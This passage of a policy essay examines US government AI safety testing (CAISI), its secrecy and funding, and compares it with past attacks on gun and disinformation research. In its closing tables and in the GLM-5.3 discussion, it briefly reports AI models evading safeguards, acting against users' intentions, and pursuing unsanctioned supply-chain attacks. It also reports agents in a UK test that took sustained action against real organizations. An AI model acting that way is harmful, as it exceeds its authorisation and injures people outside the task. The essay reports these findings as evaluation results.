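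Choosing which reports to publish by their results would be worse. If a center tested 20 American models and the safeguards of six failed, the failure rate would be 30%. If it then published all 14 passes but only three of the failures, readers would see three failures in 17 reports and put the rate at about 18%. Checking each report for errors would not reveal the omission.

There is no evidence that anyone has filtered CAISI's American results in this way. But outsiders can correct for missing results only if they know the rule for what gets published. If CAISI announced that it published full evaluations only of models with public weights, readers could trust the Chinese results as a fair sample and would know that results for closed American models were missing. The administration has announced no such rule, so readers can't tell whether a report is missing because CAISI ran no test,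 signed a confidentiality agreement, or found something embarrassing.

### The case for secrecy

Test results can help attackers by showing which model is best at breaking into computers, which trick gets past its safeguards, and which flaws in common software it can exploit. Detailed results about biological weapons could do even more damage.

Secrecy can also give defenders time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, these organizations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of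 the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Four months is long enough to fix many flaws, which is a good reason to delay releasing some results. It is a weaker reason to withhold them permanently, because secrecy protects much less once attackers have an equally capable model.

But fear of helping attackers does not explain which results CAISI has published. Z.ai had not released any cyber test results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's report gave attackers new information about a model they could download and strip of its safeguards. A closed American model is harder to misuse because its developer controls access. On security grounds alone, officials had at least as much reason to withhold CAISI's reports on Chinese models as those on American ones. They may reasonably have judged that companies needed a warning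 about a model anyone could run, but that is also an argument for publishing.

Confidentiality fits the pattern better. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and could test them without anyone's permission, but it needs American developers to share their unreleased models. A company that expected an unflattering public report might refuse. Executive Order 14409 promises to protect developers' secrets for much the same reason. Confidentiality would also explain why the center was already publishing full evaluations only of Chinese models before June.

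It would not justify withholding everything. A developer's trade secrets might include how a model works and which attacks it failed to stop, but they would hardly include whether the government tested it. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report also shows how to limit the danger to the public, by giving the rate at which the model answered sensitive biology questions without printing the questions.

### The case for a place near the White House

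CAISI is a tiny agency for its task. ABC News reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Congress gives gun research two and a half times as much as CAISI receives each year, and many researchers consider that inadequate. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, so the two figures probably cover different funds. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness work that the administration's AI plan assigns to it, which is close to UK AISI's current budget.

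Supporters of closer ties argue that the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Their argument is reasonable, because an office several levels down in the Commerce Department will struggle to get the attention of NSA or the Treasury, and its warnings achieve little if nobody with authority reads them. The administration has shown that it will act on what a model can do. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and decisions like that ought to rest on competent tests.

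But the White House has its own interest in the results, because it wants American companies to lead the world in AI. In September, Trump asked those companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Earlier in 2026, the administration also declared Anthropic, one of the companies CAISI tests, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

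If the center now published a harsh report on an Anthropic model, many readers would suspect revenge, and a mild report on a company in favor would look like a reward, even if the testers had done their work perfectly. Closer ties could therefore give the center's findings more influence inside government but make them less believable to outsiders. The added influence is still uncertain, since the center had neither a permanent director nor a larger budget by November.

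### CAISI and gun research compared

Congress imposed the main limits on gun research in published laws. The limits on CAISI have come from the executive branch, and the most important one is known from a newspaper report citing unnamed sources. That limit is easier to reverse than a rider, because a new instruction would be enough, but it is harder for opponents to challenge.

The restrictions on topics are looser than those in the Dickey Amendment. The 2025 changes shifted CAISI's focus from fairness toward security and competition with China, but did not threaten anyone with prosecution for spending money on the wrong subject. CAISI also kept much of the old safety work under another name. Its GLM-5.2 report, for example, tests whether a model will help with dangerous biology.

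The cases differ more on budgets, because CAISI has had no matching cut. A slower cut is still possible, because Executive Order 14409 gives other agencies new work without new money. If Congress later funds the classified process and regards CAISI's testing as duplication, the center could lose its funding even if no one has attacked its findings.

Denying grants would do little to restrain CAISI, since its staff do the testing themselves. Control over appointments matters more. CAISI has lost two directors since April, much as CDC's injury center lost Mark Rosenberg in 1999. But Rosenberg had run an established program for years, and Burns, one of the two CAISI directors, hardly had time to start.

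The Tiahrt Amendments keep police gun traces from researchers, and the classified process could do the same with some of the best data on AI. The order allows agencies to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention Congress or the public. Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, but they cannot reveal the contents in public debate.

The biggest difference is that CAISI's results may exist without being published. Government officials and the companies may know them while most legislators and the public do not. After 1996, many gun studies never took place, so nobody had the answers. Withholding results wastes less evidence than preventing studies, because a future administration could release the files in a day, but nobody can go back to 1998 to interview the households that CDC might have studied.

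AI test results lose their value quickly, however. In July 2026, CAISI ranked the best open-weight model level with an American model from the previous December, and by September it was reporting on a new leader. If an evaluation came out two years late, the model would probably be off the market and legislators would be arguing about its successors.

The CDC took several years to become cautious, so it is too early to know whether CAISI's staff will also start avoiding subjects. The former officials' fear of repercussions for current employees is a bad sign. The clearest evidence would be a change in which models and dangers the center chooses to test, but it does not publish a full list of them.

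## What turns a research field into a political target?

Research on online falsehoods is the closest recent parallel to gun research. House Republicans and conservative legal groups began attacking the field in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration canceled federal grants on the subject. The features the two fields share give some idea of how exposed AI safety research is.

### The winding down of Stanford's Internet Observatory

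Stanford University set up its Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. The Observatory and the University of Washington ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections and reported posts to the platforms. By the partnership's own count, the platforms acted on about 35% of the links it reported in 2020, mostly by adding a label, and removed 13%.

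The House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio, investigated these contacts. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued over the Virality Project, in which the Observatory tracked claims about COVID-19 vaccines. By June 2024 the Observatory faced two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries, according to a Washington Post article quoted in NYU Stern's *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024). Michigan Public (2024) reports that the pressure on researchers at Stanford, Washington and elsewhere had cost millions of dollars in legal fees and distracted them from their work.

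That month, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the lab was winding down. Its founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed its research director's contract, and some of the eight-person team were looking for other jobs. The election partnership had already announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones. *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* (Jackson, 2024) recounts that Jordan took credit with a post that began "Free speech wins again!"

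Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the lab's founding grants would soon run out. Both the pressure and the expiring grants may have contributed, since donors have less reason to replace grants when a lab is busy answering subpoenas. Stanford also warned that lawsuits and congressional investigations chill research.

Congress had put pressure on the CDC through its budget, and changing a budget takes a majority in both chambers. A committee chair can issue a subpoena without a vote of the full House, and a private group can file a lawsuit without anyone's approval. Because subpoenas and lawsuits don't work through the budget, they can also reach researchers who take no federal money.

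### The critics' case

The First Amendment bars the government from censoring lawful speech, but it does not prevent a private company from deleting a post. Critics believed officials had found a way around this rule by working through researchers. An official worried about a post could mention it to a researcher, who could report it to the platform, which could delete it. A lawful post would then have disappeared partly because the government disliked it, even though no official had ordered its removal.

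According to National Review's *Free Speech Wins*, the House Judiciary Committee concluded in November 2023 that the partnership's researchers had worked with federal officials and social media companies to violate Americans' free-speech rights. The committee also accused the partnership of bias, saying it had reported true statements by conservatives and mostly ignored false ones by liberals.

Some of this has a basis in fact. The partnership worked with the Department of Homeland Security during the 2020 election, and the platforms acted on many of its reports. Platforms also made mistakes about what was false. Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when it stopped because the virus's origin was still being investigated. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2024 that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured the company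 to take down posts about COVID-19.

But the platforms did nothing about nearly two-thirds of the links that the partnership reported, so they did not treat its reports as orders. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by two states and five social media users because they had not adequately linked the restrictions on their posts to federal officials. The Court ruled only on their right to sue and did not decide whether officials had broken the law.

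The critics also complained mainly about the reporting of posts, which is separate from studying how false stories spread. A university could stop reporting posts and continue the research, and Congress could forbid officials from passing requests through researchers. But the administration that took office in 2025 cut off money for the research itself.

### The NSF terminations

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order against "federal censorship". Eos reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) cited the order in April 2025, when it announced new priorities and canceled hundreds of grants. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) rules out research that has "the goal of combating" misinformation and "could be used to infringe on" Americans' protected speech. House Republicans had applied a similar test to gun data in 2015. Both tests depend on what other people might do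 with a study, though teachers as well as censors could use almost any finding about how false stories spread.

Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reports that the first round of canceled NSF grants was worth about $328 million. Nearly two dozen of the grants were for disinformation research, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment and a cybersecurity scholarship program. Disinformation research therefore made up at most about 6% of the canceled grants. Many of the others were for science education.

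One of the canceled grants belonged to Marshall Van Alstyne's team at Boston University. According to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), the team was studying ways to encourage social media users to check the sources of their own posts. Users would still decide what to post under that approach, so a policy against censorship ended research on an alternative to censorship.

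The policy may also have affected work on AI. Zimmer and Miller (2025) describe how Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost an NSF grant for teaching people about AI. Of her three NSF grants, it was the one she had thought "totally safe". NSF gave her no explanation, but she suspected the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason. NSF says it has no list of words to avoid, but researchers who hear stories like Fiesler's will probably decide for themselves which words to avoid.

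NSF refused to consider appeals on the grounds that it had not accused the researchers of wrongdoing. It also returned new proposals that did not fit its priorities, including some that outside scientists had already reviewed.

In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers that it had ended by form letter, and NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions. It kept the original end dates, so researchers who needed to make up the lost weeks had to ask for an extension. In August, a judge in New York refused to make NSF restore grants in a case brought by 16 states. Later that month the Supreme Court, in a dispute over NIH grants, indicated by five votes to four that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to resume a project, and the research team may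 have dispersed by the time a university wins there.

Also in August 2025, Trump signed the executive order that puts senior appointees in charge of grants. The appointees must check new competitions and awards against the agency's priorities and the national interest, and may not routinely defer to peer reviewers. Grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The order also directs agencies to include terms in future grants that let them end an award when it no longer fits those priorities.

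Voters elect the president but not peer reviewers, which is a fair argument for giving appointees some say over which subjects public money supports. But the order also makes it much easier to shut down a field. Opponents of gun research needed Congress to pass a rider every year. An opponent of AI safety research might now need to persuade only one appointee at NSF. A later administration could use the same power against research that conservatives value.

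### A limit that lasted ten months

In March 2013, the Senate accepted an amendment by Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, to a spending bill. The amendment barred NSF from funding political science unless the agency's director certified that a project would promote national security or the country's economic interests. Coburn thought the money, about $10 million a year, should go to more useful science. NSF canceled its next competition for political science grants. The restriction lapsed in January 2014, when Congress passed a new spending law without it.

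The Dickey Amendment, also a yearly rider, survived partly because the NRA wanted to keep it. No industry stood to lose from a study of why people vote, so few people outside Congress cared about keeping Coburn's limit. Universities and political scientists lobbied to end it. A determined senator could start a restriction by attaching it to a bill that had to pass, but keeping one in place seems to take organized support.

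### What the cases have in common

The table compares the three fields on four conditions that might make research a target.

| Condition | Guns | Online falsehoods | Political science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized opponent | The NRA | House Republicans and conservative legal groups | One senator and some allies |
| Findings that imply regulation | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Ties to advocates or government | A federal goal of fewer handguns | Reports to platforms, work with Homeland Security | Few |
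| Partisan divide | Wide, and growing | Very wide | Moderate |
| Restriction | 23 years without dedicated money | Grants canceled in 2025 | Ten months |

Three cases chosen because politicians attacked them cannot prove what caused the attacks. A proper test would also need fields that met the same conditions and escaped, such as tobacco research. It had a rich and organized opponent, its findings supported regulation, and many of its researchers worked openly with anti-smoking groups. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee tried to end a federal grant to Stanton Glantz, who studied the industry's political influence, but the effort failed and federal tobacco research continued. The conditions are therefore warning signs at best, and one of them, division between the parties over the field, may even be partly a result of the attacks.

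### Opponents and allies of AI safety

In early September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

The administration responded within days. Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good, and its donors have funded part of the AI safety field. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House in which a Trump political adviser claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" (2026,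 *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Some Democrats and technology investors also dislike the movement.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines how the criticism spread on Twitter. Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, found dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine became more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups backed by the AI industry. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see the warnings as industry hype.

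Johnston runs a group that campaigns against AI companies, and he chose accounts that were already criticizing AI safety. His data can show which of those critics were loudest, but not how much of the public's skepticism came from the industry. A sudden rise in posts doesn't prove coordination either, because many people react to the same news on the same day. Still, one of the nine lines of attack targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, so the campaign had moved from people who want regulation to people who produce evidence.

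Opponents of AI regulation also have a lot of money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology executives and investors, and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. Innovation Council Action, which has ties to two Trump advisers, planned to spend at least $100 million, according to ABC News (2026).

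Unlike gun researchers in 1996, though, AI safety researchers have rich allies. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates from both parties in the 2026 elections. Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, had raised $80 million by June, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The industry is also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees objected.

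WYSU (2026) reports that AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million in a single House primary in New York, for and against Alex Bores, who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law. The money on Bores's side may discourage politicians from attacking AI safety, but it also makes the field look like a political faction. Donors to pro-regulation candidates include researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety lab. Critics of AI safety can use campaign finance records, whereas the NRA had to build its case against gun researchers largely from officials' remarks and a policy goal from 1979.

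### The "censorship industry" comparison

The Foundation for Freedom Online, which earlier accused the Election Integrity Partnership of censorship, has now made a similar accusation against AI safety researchers. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), it describes "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who use government ties and alarming incidents to gain power over a technology. It warns that the people who define "safe" AI will also influence what AI systems tell their users.

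The article's main example of someone who moved between the two fields is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021, he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts. Two years later, he advised an OpenAI program that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The article also notes that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government, and that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders.

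The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on the accuracy of METR's tests, and one adviser to one grant program does not show that censors have taken over a field. The article's point about money is stronger. It says investors in AI companies also support the organizations that assess those companies, and Curi likewise describes Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety groups, as having close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. These ties are a conflict of interest whether or not the comparison with censorship holds.

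The comparison also fits some AI research much better than the rest. Testing whether a model can break into a web browser does not restrict anyone's speech. Research on how chatbots answer political questions, or how deepfakes affect elections, is much closer to the work that NSF stopped funding. But officials may not make this distinction. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

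Findings about AI risk often suggest a need for regulation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited recent break-ins by AI agents when they asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal program to test and monitor AI systems. But the same findings can also be useful to a government that doesn't want regulation. According to Platformer, the National Security Agency has used an advanced model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. An administration that depends on AI for defense has reasons to want accurate tests, even if it doesn't want to publish them.

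### Support in both parties

Voters are much less divided over AI than politicians' statements suggest. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Overall, 66% did, up six points since December 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, by Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted regulation.

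The parties look even closer on the danger itself. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 40% of Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI and 42% were unsure, though 77% approved of his work as president.

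The agreement weakens when safety might let other countries get ahead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that respondents to the Politico poll split over whether to slow down in that case. Trump voters were especially keen to keep America's lead.

Members of Congress have also worked across party lines. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes two bipartisan bills besides Hawley and Blumenthal's. One would require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and the other would regulate AI more broadly. Republican Senator Ted Budd had already defended CAISI's freedom to publish. But House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out action before the election, and *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that agreement remained hard to reach while Trump opposed regulation.

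Gun policy shows that broad public support can achieve little. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook shooting, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks for all gun buyers, but the Senate rejected a bill to expand them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Such figures don't measure how many people will base their vote on the issue, and the NRA's influence came largely from members who voted based on gun policy.

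AI safety could still become a Democratic cause. Rasmussen found that voters trusted Democrats more on AI, which gives the party a reason to campaign on it. Shaunna Thomas, who directs the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Democrats should take up the issue "boldly". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* adds that safety groups have fewer members and less influence than labor and environmental groups in the wider coalition against AI. If Republicans come to associate AI testing with that coalition, a senator like Budd would find testing much harder to defend.

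## Can companies, charities and other governments fill the gap?

If the federal government stops paying for evidence about AI, or keeps the results secret, others could still collect it. Private donors and a few states tried this for gun research, with mixed results. AI research has richer potential backers, including the companies that build the models and the British government, but relying on them creates problems that gun researchers never had.

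### Who paid for gun research instead

For years, some of the money came from researchers themselves. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician, ran a violence research program at the University of California, Davis for 29 years and put in $1.3 million of his own when funding was short, according to California Healthline. In 2016 California gave the program more secure funding by creating a Firearm Violence Research Center there, with $5 million over five years. The Los Angeles Times (2017) describes the center as the state's response to the federal blockade and reports that Jay Dickey himself endorsed the idea in a letter to state legislators.

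UC Davis Health's *New funding for violence prevention research in California* (2024) describes the center as the first of its kind with state funding. The University of California reported to the legislature that the center had funded 12 studies at six public universities, as well as two-year fellowships for new researchers. California could also give researchers access to its own records, such as the file of handgun sales, which no foundation could have done. But legislators included the money in a package of 11 gun-control measures, which must have confirmed the NRA's view of the research.

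The largest private effort was the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of the former energy trader John Arnold and his wife Laura, started it with $20 million in 2018, and smaller donors such as Wells Fargo and the Missouri Foundation for Health joined later. The plan was for a $50 million fund, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Arnold Ventures' *National Research Collaborative Funds New Research into Firearm Suicide* (2021) reports that the Collaborative had awarded $21 million across 44 projects by June 2021, which is less than half the planned amount and only slightly more than the founding gift.

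Still, the Collaborative's roughly $10 million a year was a lot of money for this field, and about matched what CDC and NIH had spent on gun research from 2017 to 2019. It also paid for work that federal agencies had neglected, including a method for measuring how gun policies help or harm gun owners. Kates and his co-authors had complained about that omission in 1994.

Foundations also supported RAND's reviews of gun laws, probably the most useful work of the period for legislators. RAND's own donors first paid for the reviews, and Arnold Ventures took over in June 2018, according to RAND's *Foundation Grants Support Gun Policy Research*. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation later added $4.7 million for a study of how gun laws affect injuries, deaths and crime.

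### What donors and states could not replace

Once Congress restored the money, CDC and NIH spent about $50 million a year on gun research. The Collaborative's first two years of awards equaled about five months of that spending. This difference in scale matters more for work that has to continue for decades than for a single study.

One of these is national data. In 1999 a group of foundations paid for a pilot of a system that combines death certificates with police and coroners' reports on each violent death. The pilot worked, but extending it to every state took federal money and wasn't finished until 2018. A foundation can pay a few willing states to share records for a few years, but it can't run a permanent national system or open records that the law keeps closed, such as police gun traces.

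Training researchers has the same problem. The Collaborative's third round of grants, worth $950,000, included three awards for recent PhDs and one for a dissertation. UC Davis' *$3M Robert Wood Johnson Foundation grant to fund gun violence research* describes another foundation grant, which paid for mentoring and a network of new scholars over three years. These awards help people enter the field, but they do not guarantee support for a whole career.

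State funding is not a steady substitute either. When federal funding ran into trouble again, New Jersey's Rutgers Gun Violence Research Center raised its grants to other researchers from the usual $700,000 or so to more than $1.1 million, enough for 12 projects. To do this, it gave away almost its entire research budget, which a center can hardly do every year.

### What research on AI harms needs

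Gun researchers mostly lacked money and records. Researchers studying AI's harms need different things for different questions, so a substitute that works for one question may be useless for another.

Answering some questions requires access to a model before its release. Only the developer can grant this, so no amount of charitable funding can secure it if the company refuses. Researchers can partly work around this by testing models whose weights are public, which anyone can do. In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattacks as the closed models of four to seven months earlier. A university team can therefore study roughly what the best closed models could do half a year ago, but it cannot study those models' safeguards this way.

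Other questions depend on incident and usage data, most of which developers hold. Outsiders can sometimes use public data instead. UK AISI, for example, analyzed 177,000 tools that programmers had built for AI agents to see what agents do. Governments can also require reports, and a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Other researchers can use such reports only if the government shares them.

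Trials with people need less help from companies. Researchers mainly need volunteers, staff and time to find out whether a chatbot makes a novice more dangerous or a lonely person lonelier, and a charity can pay for all three.

Studies of whole populations are the hardest to arrange. Gun researchers compare states that passed a law with states that did not, but a new chatbot usually becomes available across the country on the same day, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. A rare exception came in 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks and economists studied how programmers' output changed. Interruptions like this are more useful for studying work than for studying slow or uncommon harms.

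### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best example of a trial with people is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI helps untrained people do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

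The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three central tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

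That outcome was completing all three tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed. The AI group did better at keeping cells alive, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

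This result doesn't prove that AI gave no help, because the trial was much better at ruling out an enormous effect than a moderate one. The team chose the number of participants expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Cheaper tests had suggested a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology problems, and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Answering questions about cells is evidently a different skill from keeping them alive in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can demonstrate physical techniques.

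The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one of its leaders, writing for METR (2026). That is less than the $2.6 million that Congress took from gun research in 1996, even before adjusting for inflation. The same leader says the main obstacle to more such trials is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation. If that is right, larger grants alone can't solve the problem. Long-term training, which philanthropists struggled to provide for gun research, matters here too.

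Results also age quickly. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers added two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 5.5 and the first GPT-6 models. A legislator who cites the trial in 2027 will be citing evidence about products that few people still use.

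METR's proposed remedy is to run such a trial about twice a year and use each one to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. At the same price, two trials would cost $3.8 million a year, and probably less once a permanent team exists. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten a released model's safeguards when a later trial finds a danger. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

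An aging result can still be useful. Before the trial, specialists disagreed about how often novices would succeed even without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. Later trials can also use this one as a baseline for measuring change.

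### No death certificates for AI

Stark and Shah could estimate the shortage of gun research because death certificates record gun deaths, but no code on a certificate shows that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. The statistics classify the death by the method used, and the family might find the conversation on a phone months later or never look for it.

The worst AI harms would also be hard to survey. Nobody has used AI to start a pandemic, so the death count is zero, and a line fitted to past deaths would imply that the subject deserves no research. The reason to study such a risk is what might happen, which a method based on mortality leaves out.

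Other methods from gun research would partly work for AI. Chien and colleagues tracked gun papers as a share of all papers in the same disciplines, and somebody could do the same for papers on AI harms without counting any victims. But AI harms research barely existed ten years ago and has grown very fast since, so the number of papers would still rise steeply even if political pressure cut that growth in half. Much of the evidence also appears in company documents and institute blogs instead of journals, and companies may keep some test results private. It took gun researchers about twenty years to learn roughly how much research they had lost, and AI researchers might not be able to tell even after that long.

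### What charities can pay for

Charitable funders give much more to AI safety research than they gave to gun research at a comparable stage. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals, twice the gift that started the gun Collaborative. At about the same time, Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects. Both sums would pay for several trials like the one in Boston.

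Private funders can also act quickly and support subjects that an administration dislikes, such as research on online falsehoods. Their grants don't need a senior appointee's approval and aren't subject to riders on spending bills.

Charities that fund this research depend on a few donors, many of whom made their money in technology. Coefficient Giving's ties to executives at Anthropic and other AI companies already give critics of the field something to attack. A foundation can also change its priorities faster than Congress can. The National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research never found enough additional donors to reach its fundraising target, even though mass shootings kept the subject in the news.

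The cost of good tests is a growing problem. Models often do better with more computing power, so an evaluator on a tight budget may underestimate them. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A small nonprofit that runs a cheaper test could honestly report that a model is safe when a well-funded attacker would be able to do harm with it. More money would fix this, but developers, who sell the computing power, can also fix it by giving evaluators free use of their models.

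### What the British institute can do

British researchers could do little about the shortage of American gun research because they didn't have the guns or the records. But AI models are the same in Britain as in the United States, so a UK AISI test of a model's hacking ability is as informative for Congress as a CAISI test.

UK AISI also already had about eight times CAISI's budget. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts that at $161 million, about two years of the institute's existing budget. The institute's technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by the end of 2025.

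The institute also funds outside research. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund's backers include governments, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, which shows how hard it is to separate government, charity and company funding.

Most importantly, UK AISI has kept publishing reports on American models. This table gives the main ones from its list of publications. A supply-chain attack breaks into a target through software it relies on.

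| Published | Model | Subject or finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the US institute) | Tests before release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 (with the US institute) | Tests before release |
| November 2025 | Three Claude models, one of them unreleased | Whether they act against their users' intentions |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Much better than earlier models at multi-step cyberattacks |
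| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of the simulated attacks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Why it pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack |

Several of these reports can't have pleased the developers. The last one also concerned an embarrassing incident for the institute, which had disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organizations. Since the institute publishes its own accidents, it is probably not hiding much on behalf of companies. However, most of the models it tested never got a public report of their own. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and its first overview gave the results in aggregate, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier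 AI Trends Report* (2025) explains.

The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The White House exploited this weakness in September 2026. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

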